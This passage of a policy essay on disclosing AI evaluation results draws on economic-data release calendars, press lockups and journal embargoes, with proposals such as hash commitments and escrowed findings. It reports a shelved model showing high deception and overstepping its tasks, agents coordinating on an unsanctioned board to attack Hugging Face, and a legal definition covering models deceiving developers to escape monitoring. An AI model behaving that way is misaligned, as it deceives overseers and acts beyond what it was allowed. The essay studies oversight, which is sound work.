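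The proposal is sensible for ordinary results, but it barely covers findings that require other countries to act. If testers in London learn that a model can break into the control software of a common type of power station, they cannot reasonably wait for the model's launch before telling a country that has many of them. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that later work should divide them. One useful division would separate a warning from the result behind it. The institute could tell its counterparts which product to patch without naming the model, giving its scores or saying that an AI found the flaw. The company's secrets would then stay within the institute, though a clever recipient might guess where the warning came from.

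### Briefing, summary, results or model

A developer that decides to tell a government about a finding has four main options. Each gives officials more information to work with than the one before, but also increases the amount that could leak.

| What the government gets | Who should get it | When | What recipients should agree not to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spoken briefing on the headline result | Ministers and their advisers | An hour or two before release | Comment before release, or ask for changes |
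| A written summary with advice on defence | Heads of agencies with systems to protect | Once the agency has said what it will do with the time | Forward it, or use it to trade or to choose suppliers |
| Full results, including unfixed flaws | Named technical staff who will check or fix something | As soon as they can start work | Exploit the flaws |
| Access to the model | Government testers | Weeks before release, for all governments at once | Use the model for anything except the agreed tests |

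An oral briefing gives officials no document to photograph or post. After a briefing in 2018, Trump gave traders only a hint that the news was good, whereas in 2026 actual figures from the summary were posted online. But people misremember what they hear, so the developer should keep a written record of what it said. Otherwise, nobody could check a minister's later claim that the developer had played down a danger.

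A written summary suits an agency that has to organise work across many offices. It should set out what the offices need to do and by when, and include as little as possible about how the testers reached the result. If staff can follow the advice without knowing which model was tested, the summary need not name it.

When a government receives full results, its hardest promise to enforce is not to exploit the flaws they reveal, because outsiders would rarely find out that a spy agency had broken it. A developer can depend less on that promise by telling the maker of the affected software on the same day as the government. Once the maker is working on a patch, the flaw will soon be useless for spying, so the agency has more reason to help fix it than to keep it secret.

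Unlike the other options, access to the model lets the government produce its own finding. The developer no longer decides what the headline result is, which makes the test more credible, but it also no longer controls who hears that result. Developers should therefore ask the agency for the same precautions that developers take themselves, including a named list of people and a ban on trading that covers prediction markets. They can cite the US order's reference to "insider-risk" requirements when asking for both.

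All four options need a rule for what officials may say once the finding is out. OMB's half-hour of silence is meant to separate the facts from political interpretation. An AI finding needs a longer silence, perhaps a day, because people have a long document to read. The silence should not cover practical instructions. If hospitals have to install a patch, the responsible agency should tell them when the finding is released, in wording already agreed with the developer.

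The ONS practice of publishing each exception is also easy to copy. A system card could list every government body that learned of the finding early, with the date and what it received. The developer might have to withhold some entries until a flaw was fixed. Investigators of suspicious trades would then know where to start, and readers could see whether officials had the finding an hour or two months before publication.

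## Making sure the finding is published

If no release time is set, controls on early access can keep a finding secret for good. Statistical agencies dealt with this by giving up the choice of whether and when to publish. AI developers still have that choice, and in June 2026 the US government stopped its own AI testers from publishing at all.

### Dates fixed before the results

Under the White House rule on economic indicators, agencies set their release dates before the year begins. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the date it will publish October's jobs figures long before it collects the data, when nobody can know whether the results will please the president. The bureau may change the date only for special, unforeseen reasons, and it has to explain the change in public.

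An agency bound by a release calendar cannot hold a bad figure until after an election or rush out a good one before it, and people would notice a missing report. Without a calendar, outsiders can infer much less from silence. Suppose that developers have tested half of all new models for some dangerous ability, that one test in five gives a bad result, and that developers publish only the good results. Outsiders will hear nothing about 60% of the models, made up of the 50% that nobody tested and the 10% that did badly. Only one in six of these unreported models has a bad result, so a developer can stay quiet without arousing much suspicion. If everyone knew that each model had been tested and that the result was due today, they could infer that any result not published was bad.

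Fixed dates would be of little use if a political appointee could rewrite the report the night before, so career statisticians decide what goes into it, and appointees see it only once it is finished. The agency then publishes the figure, whatever it is. Most announcements need somebody's approval, and other people can lobby that person. A scheduled report goes out by default, and stopping it would be much more conspicuous.

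The arrangement faced a hard test on August 1, 2025, when the bureau reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and alleged without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The figures were already out, so firing her could not suppress them. But it could make a later commissioner more timid, and a release calendar can't prevent that. A calendar also can't produce data that nobody collected. A government shutdown that autumn stopped the bureau's household survey, so the US has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, though the gap and the reason for it were public.

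### System cards follow the product

AI developers usually publish their findings when they launch the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A company that chooses its launch date therefore also chooses when the public learns about the risks, and what other news will be competing for attention.

OpenAI had warned about Astra weeks before the launch, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* repeated the warning on August 18. But nothing required the company to give that warning. If it had kept quiet, outsiders would not have known to ask.

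The next model shows what can happen when there is no launch. On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the report later that day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told journalists that it scrapped the release because GPT-6.1 had shown high levels of deception in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions. OpenAI's annual developer event was the next day. The company may have planned to announce the decision there, or later, or never, but the newspaper's report determined when it became public.

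*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) relays Jain's explanation that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep in pursuit of a task. The explanation did not include the size of these increases. It would be true whether the rate of deception had risen from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 30%. An outsider would also want to know what the tests were, how many the model failed, and whether anyone outside OpenAI had seen the results.

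OpenAI usually publishes such details on its Deployment Safety Hub, whose stated contents are safety evaluations and system cards for "deployed AI systems". A model withdrawn before launch has no obvious place there. On November 17 OpenAI added its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the models it did release and includes a section on a form of deception. Jackson notes that OpenAI had said it would keep using GPT-6.1's base model for later versions of GPT-6. The shelved model's scores are therefore the natural comparison for its successors' scores. If GPT-6.2 did much better on the same tests, OpenAI probably fixed something, but if it did about as well, the company may have relaxed its standard for release.

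Findings about a model that never ships also matter because employees may still use it, thieves may steal it, and another developer may be about to run into the same problem. Jackson adds that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, so its decision not to sell this one did not remove the danger. The public had to take OpenAI's word that it would handle the model safely in the meantime.

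However, a duty to publish could discourage companies from shelving models, which is expensive and, in this case, was probably the responsible choice. A company that expects to have to publish every embarrassing score may be slower to shelve its next model, or may test it less thoroughly. Requiring the same details for released models would reduce the first problem, because companies could no longer avoid publishing them by launching. Companies might still test less, so the rule would also have to specify some minimum tests.

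### The halt to CAISI's reports

A government tester could publish findings that a developer does not. Until mid-2026, CAISI did some of this work, including public evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The latest one that Senator Ted Budd cites came out on May 1.

On June 9, a week after President Trump signed the order on testing frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. The Commerce Department had already removed a description of three of CAISI's testing agreements from the department's website in May without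 explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should help to assess dangerous models and that foreign governments might try to steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The request did not succeed, and by August other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

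On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The evidence for the new arrangement comes from two anonymous people. The story gives no example of a changed finding, but outsiders have no way to find one while the center publishes nothing.

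### The framework nobody could read

The government also withheld the rules under which it was testing models. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework required by the June order was finished, but would not describe its contents. The official said the framework was not classified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark appears in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the framework.

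On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal bodies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. It sued on September 1. It wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the legal authority behind the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified tests or any model's results, so even a complete victory would have shown the public how the government handles findings, but not the findings themselves.

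The first records arrived quickly, but almost all of their 132 pages were blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of many of the redacted pages. Readers could learn little more than the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each record's title or description, its date and the reason for withholding it. The 30 records totaled 60 pages. One was the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another was a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority. The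 other 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model early. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it came despite the September agreement. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

Those reasons are hard to reconcile with the remark in August. To withhold the framework, the government relied partly on the Act's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified records. It argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The public record does not show whether the official spoke imprecisely, only part of the document is sensitive, or somebody classified it later, which US rules allow in some circumstances.

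Keeping the partners' names secret is easier to defend. A list of the organisations that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. The reason given in the index, that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists, is weaker.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies

According to the Journal, the June instruction arose from officials' worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

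A government tester may know things that a private one does not. If the NSA helps to design a test, the test may reflect what the agency knows about weak points in American systems. A foreign intelligence service would learn what the US is worried about from a published result showing that a model can break one type of industrial controller but not another. Scores that are harmless one at a time could, over a year, show which company's model is most worth stealing. People also take an official result more seriously than a company's own claim, as they did when Britain confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses in December. Developers, who lend CAISI their models voluntarily, may lend fewer if they expect it to publish. A fixed release date would add to these problems because it could fall before hospitals had patched their systems.

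Much of this is right, but it mostly supports withholding methods and details, or delaying a result while someone fixes a flaw. The instruction to CAISI was far broader. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's open models, so China's government learns little from an American report about their weaknesses. If the report is withheld, American companies lose a warning they could use when choosing between models.

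Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its results, and developers have evidently still been willing to work with it, so the worry about access is also weaker than it looks. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to the institute in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable, and none credited to CAISI. Developers might be less willing if the institute's reports were harsher, or if it published without showing them a draft.

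Protect Democracy's best example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks later. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 transcripts. They described how some 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. If companies and evaluators can explain a real attack in this detail within weeks, a government should be able to publish at least the main conclusion of a test. Protect Democracy also pointed out that people trying to prevent a repeat could not tell whether the government's framework tests for that kind of behaviour.

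The security case for secrecy is weakest for the framework. One good reason to hide a testing rule is to stop developers from tuning their models to stay just under the threshold, but the developers that could do so are the participating AI companies, which have already seen the framework. Secrecy instead kept the rule from Congress, smaller companies and the public.

None of the replies shows that CAISI should have published everything at once. A pause of a few weeks with a set end date would have been reasonable while agencies worked out new procedures, but five months later there was still no end date.

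### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union each have rules that require some publication. California's law, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and after amendments in 2026 its publication rules largely follow California's. The EU's code of practice binds only the developers that signed it.

| Rules | What the public gets | When | What the developer may remove | Who can check the removals |
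|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A report on each new frontier model; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the day of deployment | Material whose publication would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | Nobody routinely; the attorney general enforces the law |
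| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same | Largely the same, from 2027 | Largely the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers; the attorney general enforces the law |
| EU code of practice | A summary of the safety report, where the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risk | No fixed date | Material that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office, which receives the report itself |

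California has the more useful rule on redactions. A developer that removes something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. That description is close to what an outsider needs to challenge an overly broad hazard claim. But the developer holds the only complete copy, and no official regularly compares it with the published version. The law protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, so a misleading redaction might come to light that way. The European system is better at checking, though it informs the public less well.

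None of these rules would clearly have made OpenAI publish its findings on GPT-6.1 Astra. California requires the public report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to others. Giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. The European report is due when a model goes on the market. OpenAI did neither with GPT-6.1. If it used the model internally, it may have owed California a risk summary, but those summaries are confidential.

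California also requires developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents". These can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out. This exception makes some sense, because companies might stop looking for deception if they had to report every case they found. But it also lets a developer find the behaviour in such a test and shelve the model without having to report it.

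The legal duties also may not match the company's own thresholds. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It also has an older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical under the older framework, which the company can change.

A developer that lends an unreleased model to trusted partners under the federal scheme may instead have to publish too soon. California's definition of deployment, read plainly, includes letting those partners use the model for their own work, so a public report would be due the day they get access, possibly weeks before the general launch. Federal officials might want the same facts kept secret. SB 53 allows redactions for national security, but even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the model existed.

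### Four ways to prevent burying

A deadline is the simplest remedy. A developer could promise to publish the headline result and scores of every dangerous-capability evaluation within 30 days, whether or not it launches the model. Deciding when the 30 days begin is harder. It is safer to start them when the planned tests end or when the developer decides to shelve the model, whichever comes first, because if they start at the developer's official judgement, it can delay that judgement by running more tests. Under this rule, the GPT-6.1 results would have been due by October 28 at the latest, almost three weeks before the card for GPT-6.2 came out. The developer could have more time if it named the kind of flaw being fixed and gave a new date.

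When a finding cannot come out in 30 days, the developer could publish a notice that it exists, with the type of test, the date the test ended, the reason for withholding the result and the date of the next review. The index in the Protect Democracy case, which was legally required, did roughly this. It revealed nothing about the framework's contents, but outsiders learned that the document was seven pages long and that the government was still sending out partners' names on September 17.

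If a developer issued a notice only after finding something alarming, the notice would reveal that it had. The developer should therefore list every evaluation on a fixed schedule, for example once a quarter. This is the nearest AI equivalent of a statistical agency's release calendar. In January, a developer can announce the day in June when it will list whatever it has tested, even though it doesn't yet know what it will discover.

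Notices do not stop a company from quietly rewriting the finding before it finally publishes. A cryptographic hash does. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. The developer combines its finding, m, with a long random number, r, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function and c is the resulting string. When the developer later releases r and m, anyone can run the calculation and confirm that it gives the same c. The random number is necessary because some findings are easy to guess. If m were only "the model is Critical" or "the model is not Critical", an outsider could hash both sentences and see which one matched.

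Publishing the hash c takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the result. It proves that the document existed on that date and has not changed since, but not that it was written honestly, and it cannot make the developer release it. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of two versions and later reveal the more flattering one. Attaching a single hash to each entry in the quarterly list would prevent that.

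To make sure somebody can eventually open the finding, the developer can leave a sealed copy with an independent body, with instructions to release it on a set date or if the company breaks its promise. This is the strongest protection against the company burying the finding, and the only one of the four that works if the company later refuses to cooperate. It also adds people who could leak. Three custodians who can read a finding for 180 days add 540 person-days of exposure, or about a 1.1% chance of a leak at the made-up rate of 1 in 50,000 per person-day. Encryption can remove most of that risk. The developer encrypts the copy, splits the key into three parts, and gives one part to each custodian. Opening the copy takes any two parts, so no custodian can read the finding alone.

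Choosing the custodians is harder than splitting the key. A body whose staff answer informally to the White House would be a poor choice for a finding that might embarrass the White House. A foreign safety institute might be under pressure from its own government, and an auditor depends on the developer's fees. Splitting the key so that any two of the three could open the file would be better than relying on one of them, because no custodian acting alone could open it early or block its release.

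For most findings, a developer could manage with the quarterly list, a hash for each entry and a deadline for the headline results. It would need sealed copies only for the few findings it expects to withhold for months. A contract with the custodians, or a law, would be harder to abandon than a voluntary promise, which the developer could drop when money is tight.

Government testers need a law more than developers do, since a single instruction was enough to silence CAISI. The 1909 crop law required the Department of Agriculture to publish by a set date each month. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's existing functions into law and so give it some protection from a hostile administration. Such a bill should also set a deadline for publishing the main result of each evaluation, with a short list of permitted reasons for delay. Officials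 who wanted to stop a report would then have to give one of those reasons in public or break the law.

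## Press lockups for crop and jobs reports, and why they ended

Even a report released on time can be misreported in its first hour, when most people hear about it. From the mid-1980s, the Labor Department tried to prevent this by shutting reporters in a room with its most important figures for half an hour before release, so that they could read the tables, question the statisticians and prepare accurate stories. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had long done much the same with its crop reports. Both departments have since ended the practice, partly because some news organisations were using it to sell traders faster access to the figures.

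### A jobs-day session

In 1988 the Labor Department built a windowless cinderblock room for press lockups at its Washington headquarters. *Locked-Up Journalists. Espionage Investigations. Constitutional Challenges* (Goodman, 2020) describes a typical session. The doors opened just after 7:30 a.m. Reporters put their phones, keys, wallets and fountain pens in lockers, passed a security check and signed an eight-page contract. At 8:00 staff from the Bureau of Labor Statistics handed out paper copies of the jobs report and gave a briefing. About two dozen reporters then wrote their stories on computers with no outside connection, under a large atomic clock, while officials counted down. At 8:30 an official threw a master switch that connected the computers to the internet, and the stories went out together.

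Only credentialed organisations could attend the Labor Department's lockups. About a dozen had credentials by 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Questions and Answers about Eliminating Electronics from DOL Lock-up Facility*, and on some mornings only a handful came. Sessions lasted 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the report. At USDA, six news services had 90 minutes with each crop report.

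### How some readers got ahead

In the 1980s reporters telephoned their stories to their offices, and a few seconds' delay hardly mattered. By the 2010s, trading firms had software that could trade within a fraction of a second of receiving a figure. Some organisations in the lockup sold these firms high-speed feeds of the numbers in a form their software could read directly. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over the Release of the UI Weekly Claims Report Need Improvement* (2014) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some clients paid $375,000 a year.

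The news feeds' clients got the figures first without anyone breaking the rules. During the half-hour lockup, news organisations loaded the figures into their feeds, which sent them out the instant the lines opened. Everyone else had to wait for the department to post the report on its website, which sometimes took up to five minutes, and then download it and find the number. The auditors pointed out that even with faster posting, people outside would still have had to download the figures while the feeds' clients were already receiving them.

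A lead of a few seconds was enough to give traders an advantage. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Timing of Market Reactions to Data Releases* (2024) describes two studies of trading between 2008 and 2013. Both found that most of the price response came within three or four seconds of an announcement and that price movements had no detectable connection to it after about nine seconds, so anyone who waited five minutes for a web page missed the whole reaction.

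### The security review of 2011

In the first half of 2011, FBI agents visited Carl Fillichio, the Labor Department's head of public affairs, about an investigation involving the department. Within days he hired Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, to examine the press room. A Sandia team watched the July 8 session and checked the area for radio signals.

The *CleanSweep Red Team Report* (Maruoka, 2011), the public summary of the review, identified the news organisations' own computers and private data lines as the main problem. Officials could not tell what this equipment was doing, and the organisations' technicians had to enter the department's communications closets to maintain it. Sandia recommended that the department replace the computers with its own and remove the private lines. It also said that algorithmic traders or their agents might be attending as press,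 and suggested stricter rules on who could get in.

The review did not cover the department's own staff or the systems they used to produce the figures, although Maruoka called these the most likely sources of a leak. The department therefore spent the next year arguing with reporters about what may have been the smaller risk.

In spring 2012 the Labor Department announced that reporters would have to use government computers. The Online News Association's *Media coalition protests U.S. Department of Labor Press Lock-Ups Policy* (2012) objected that officials could read unpublished drafts, and that sending every story through one government system would create "a single point of failure". Daniel Moss of Bloomberg News told a House committee that the department had even wanted reporters to use government notebooks and pens. Representative Jackie Speier was unsympathetic, saying "This is about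 what works for Wall Street," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Fillichio could not mention the FBI investigation, so critics accused him of trying to solve a problem that didn't exist.

The two sides compromised that summer. Government Executive's *Labor Department tries a new way of releasing sensitive jobs data* reported that news organisations could still use their own equipment if they bought it from the manufacturer or an authorised reseller and had it shipped straight to the department. The department kept the computers in locked boxes, and reporters could touch only the screen, keyboard, mouse and disc drive. The department could permanently bar anyone who broke the rules, along with their employer. In November 2012 Sandia judged the new controls sufficient to prevent an early release.

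Officials had some reason to worry about equipment they did not control. In August 2012 Bloomberg reported itself to the Commerce Department, which ran its own press room. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report of Investigation Bloomberg Financial News*, Bloomberg had installed two devices from a supplier that May to speed up its transmissions, and later came to believe the devices could defeat the controls on when data left the room.

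### Two audits

The 2014 audit began with a mistake in August 2012, when Labor Department staff accidentally posted the weekly count of unemployment claims a day early. The auditors examined that mistake and also criticised the press lockup. They argued that the department had secured the figures until 8:30 but had done nothing about the head start that paying clients got afterwards. A senior public affairs official told them that what happened after the release was a matter for market regulators.

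The auditors proposed that reporters should still see the figures early but send nothing out until some time after the public release. They said the department should consider closing the lockup if it could not find a workable arrangement. The department replied that the auditors had not studied the lockup carefully enough to judge its value to journalism. It also admitted that press lockups "can never be totally secure and operate on the honor system".

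An early release in September 2014 showed how the pursuit of speed could cause a leak. Before a session on producer prices, several news organisations complained that their internet lines were not working. Technicians plugged and unplugged cables to fix them while the reporters had the data, and accidentally gave one organisation a live connection. Its software already held the figures and kept trying to connect, so it sent them to clients two minutes early. The organisation's reporters noticed at once and told officials.

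The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *The Department Remains Vulnerable to Premature Release of Embargoed Economic Data* (2016) recommended banning such software. The office also found that two releases in December 2008 had gone out early, one by three and a half minutes and the other by about 25 seconds, and suspected that the software had caused these too. The department disputed this, saying it knew of no evidence that the software had contributed to them.

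### The closures

USDA acted first, announcing in July 2018 that reporters would lose their early access from August 1. Its website took about two seconds to post a report, and in that time traders made millions of dollars' worth of trades before they could have seen the public version. USDA inferred that the traders were paying news agencies for a head start, although it named none of them. Officials said that farm groups and other small users of the data had complained.

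Farm journalists thought the change would hurt those same people. In *USDA Ends Report Access for Media* (2018), Greg Horstmeier, editor of the farm news service DTN, said its first story usually reached readers within a minute of the release. After the change, he said, its reporters would have to start sifting through dozens of pages at noon, and anyone who could afford software to read the website would be 10 to 30 minutes ahead of the average person. Bloomberg's *Flash Boys on the Farm* quotes finance professor Jim Angel, who predicted that traders would simply compete to read the website first. USDA answered that its website could serve millions of connections and that it gave none of them priority.

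In January 2020 the Labor Department announced a milder measure, which was to remove all computers from the lockup room from March 1. Reporters would still get their half-hour with the report, but they would work with pen and paper and leave at the release time to file their stories. According to Bloomberg's *US Dismisses Media Objections to Economic-Release Changes*, five news organisations, including Bloomberg, objected that delaying reporters would help traders whose software could read the department's website in a fraction of a second, that the public would overload the site, and that the ban violated the First Amendment. On February 7 the site failed for a time during the release of the jobs report, while news organisations published from the lockup over their own lines. The Commissioner of Labor Statistics, William Beach, replied that the department had improved its systems and had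 managed online-only releases before, when bad weather cancelled a lockup.

The department postponed the ban, and then the lockup room closed on March 20 because of the pandemic. After two jobs reports came out without a lockup, the department decided it did not need one. In *Announcing Discontinuation of the DOL Lock-Up Facility* (2020), the Bureau of Labor Statistics ended early access permanently from June 3. The bureau noted that in May the Associated Press was still advertising its fast delivery from lockups, on a page titled "Microseconds Matter". It acknowledged that some high-speed traders might keep an advantage, but said the department would no longer have any part in it. Beach told Goodman that he did not think anyone would leak intentionally, but that it had become impossible to keep ahead of the technology.

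### What happened afterwards

The end of USDA's press lockup in August 2018 had little measurable effect on crop markets. *The impact of the change in USDA announcement release procedures* (Indriawan, Martinez and Tse, 2021) compared trading around USDA reports before and after the change. It found no statistically significant difference in volatility, high-speed trading or how easily people could buy and sell. A 2020 study by Adjemian and Irwin also found no increase in price volatility, according to Virginia Tech's *How Long Does the Market Reaction Last*.

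These studies found neither the predicted disruption nor a measurable improvement from taking away the fast feeds. The feeds may have mattered less than USDA thought, or the fastest firms may have switched to reading the website, as Angel predicted. Studies of the whole market cannot show which traders gained, or whether farmers understood the reports less well.

The warnings about websites proved more accurate. In November 2019, USDA's sites went down for about six minutes when the monthly supply and demand report was due, and corn prices rose while traders waited, according to Bloomberg's *USDA Delay in Monthly Farm Figures Report Leaves Market Fuming* (2019). In April 2021, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' site crashed, delaying producer price data by 25 minutes. MNI's *US Economic Data First Available Outside of US* reports the crash and adds that figures from the site often reached Frankfurt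 and London before Chicago and New York. MNI had attended the lockups and wanted early access back, so it was not neutral. But unequal access has continued. In August 2024, three banks got a delayed jobs figure by telephone before it was online, according to Bloomberg's *Fair Access to US Data Questioned Yet Again After Delayed Report* (2024).

There is less evidence about accuracy. In a May 2020 letter to news organisations, Beach wrote that reporters had published accurate stories within minutes of the online releases, and that at least one story came out sooner than its equivalent from the last jobs-day lockup. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) was defending its own decision, and the letter contained no error counts or comparisons of story quality. The claim is still believable, because a jobs report has much the same layout every month and experienced reporters know which numbers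 to look for.

### Early briefings on AI findings

A system card is much harder to report quickly than a jobs report, because it is long and many of its tests may be new to the reader. A reporter who saw GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would have needed time to find OpenAI's doubts about it and to compare it with Irregular's less alarming results. The Labor Department's experience is therefore weak evidence that reporters can do without early access to an AI finding.

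Markets may also take longer to absorb longer documents. The Council of Economic Advisers' analysis of economic announcements from 2021 to 2023 found that prices had almost stopped reacting after five minutes. One study summarised by Virginia Tech found that after crop reports, which run to dozens of pages, the gap between buying and selling prices took about twenty minutes to narrow. The markets differ in other ways too, so length may not be the reason.

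Reporters can now have an AI model summarise a system card almost immediately, which weakens the case for giving them early access. But somebody still has to check the summary, and only the testers can answer questions about what the card leaves out. Independent experts would be at least as useful at a lockup as reporters, because someone who knows a benchmark well can point out an inflated score before reporters publish it.

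A short briefing carries little risk of a leak. Thirty people reading a card for three hours add 3.75 person-days of exposure, which at the made-up leak rate used earlier means less than a 0.01% chance of a leak. Sending them the card three days early, on only a promise to keep it quiet, would add 90 person-days and a 0.18% chance. But the formula covers only people, and the 2014 leak came from software. A developer can avoid that problem by adopting the Labor Department's unused plan of paper notes, no electronics and no lines out of the room. Using paper also prevents the company from reading reporters' drafts. Their stories would appear some minutes after the release, but that delay would matter only to a trader, not to someone trying to understand the model.

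A developer can reduce the risk further by publishing the headline result first. OpenAI did this with Astra, announcing the Critical judgement two days before the card. If it had invited reporters and experts to read the card on the morning of its release, they would have learned little that a trader would pay for, except that the launch was hours away. That would still have been valuable on a prediction market, so everyone in the room would have needed to accept a trading ban. With those precautions, a few hours' early reading is probably worth the risk for a long and technical card. It isn't for a headline result alone, which reporters can explain within minutes of its release.

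Deciding whom to invite may cause more trouble than leaks. The Labor Department had a committee of career employees review press credentials. An AI developer that chose its own guests could leave out its critics, or stop inviting a reporter who had written a hostile story. It could instead let a journalists' association choose the reporters and a scientific society choose the experts. It should also publish the guest list and a transcript of the questions and answers when it releases the findings, so that everyone can see what the guests were told.

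## Embargoes in science journalism and how they are broken

Science journals also show reporters unreleased findings, but they rely on a promise instead of a locked room. Under an embargo, a reporter receives a paper early and agrees to publish nothing about it before a set time. Reporters can spend several days reading the paper at their own desks and calling other scientists about it, but any of them could break the embargo by publishing immediately.

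### How a journal embargo runs

Many embargoed papers reach reporters through EurekAlert!, a website run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*. A former university press officer describes the weekly routine in Contingent Ideas' *Science paper Thursday*. Early in the week, AAAS sends journalists a list of the papers *Science* will put online that Thursday, with press releases for the ones most likely to interest the public. University press officers post their own releases on the site. To get the account they need to read any of this, journalists must promise not to break embargoes. Cutts (2026), in *What is research journal embargo?*, points out that this is why stories about papers in *Science* tend to appear on Thursday afternoons.

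Publishers decide who can see papers under embargo. PLOS, which publishes free online journals, gives access under its *Embargo Policy* to journalists and freelancers who write for publications registered with EurekAlert!, and sometimes to science bloggers "of good standing". It lifts its embargoes at 2 p.m. US Eastern time on the day of publication.

The journal or conference organiser normally decides when an embargo lifts, and EurekAlert! may reject an embargo that it cannot easily verify. It doesn't allow embargoes on business news, grants or books, and warns that reporters may see "arbitrary" embargoes as a way to create hype (EurekAlert!, 2018). Press officers can post material up to two weeks before the embargo lifts if the journal allows it, but the *Science* journals allow only four days. In a 2017 survey of reporters who use the site, most thought five days was best.

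### The Ingelfinger rule

A second policy restricts the scientists. In the late 1960s Franz Ingelfinger, editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said his journal would not publish research that had already appeared in the media or been submitted to another journal. Many other journals adopted the rule. A later version, quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, made exceptions for abstracts published for scientific meetings and for news reports based only on formal public talks at those meetings. The journal discouraged press conferences at the meetings.

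Relman (1988), in *More on the Ingelfinger rule*, explained that the journal's embargo was a separate policy, an agreement with the media about timing. The two policies support each other. An embargo would be much weaker if scientists could give the story to a reporter who had not agreed to it. Under the Ingelfinger rule, a scientist who did so would risk losing a publication in a leading journal, a heavier penalty than a reporter's loss of early access.

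Preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, have weakened the rule. *The Lancet* accepts papers that have already appeared as preprints, according to Bioethics Today's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*. The article also mentions the worry that patients might misread a preprint and stop taking prescribed medicine. In its *Publication embargo* policy, BMJ asks authors whether they have already posted or publicised their work and warns that extensive early coverage may rule out a press release, which is a much milder penalty than rejecting the paper.

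AI developers publish their own system cards, so no outside editor can penalise a developer for giving a favourite reporter the story first. An outside evaluator's contract can partly replace the Ingelfinger rule, but it binds only the evaluator.

### How embargoes break

Some outlets publish early because they never agreed to wait. In *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*, a post on journalist Ivan Oransky's blog Embargo Watch, an organisation concedes that the outlet's refusal "was certainly their right". Some organisers claim wider authority. The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) states that the embargo on its 2026 meeting covers the abstracts even if a reporter gets them from another source. It can suspend the press credentials of a reporter who breaks the embargo, but this wouldn't deter someone who doesn't want to attend.

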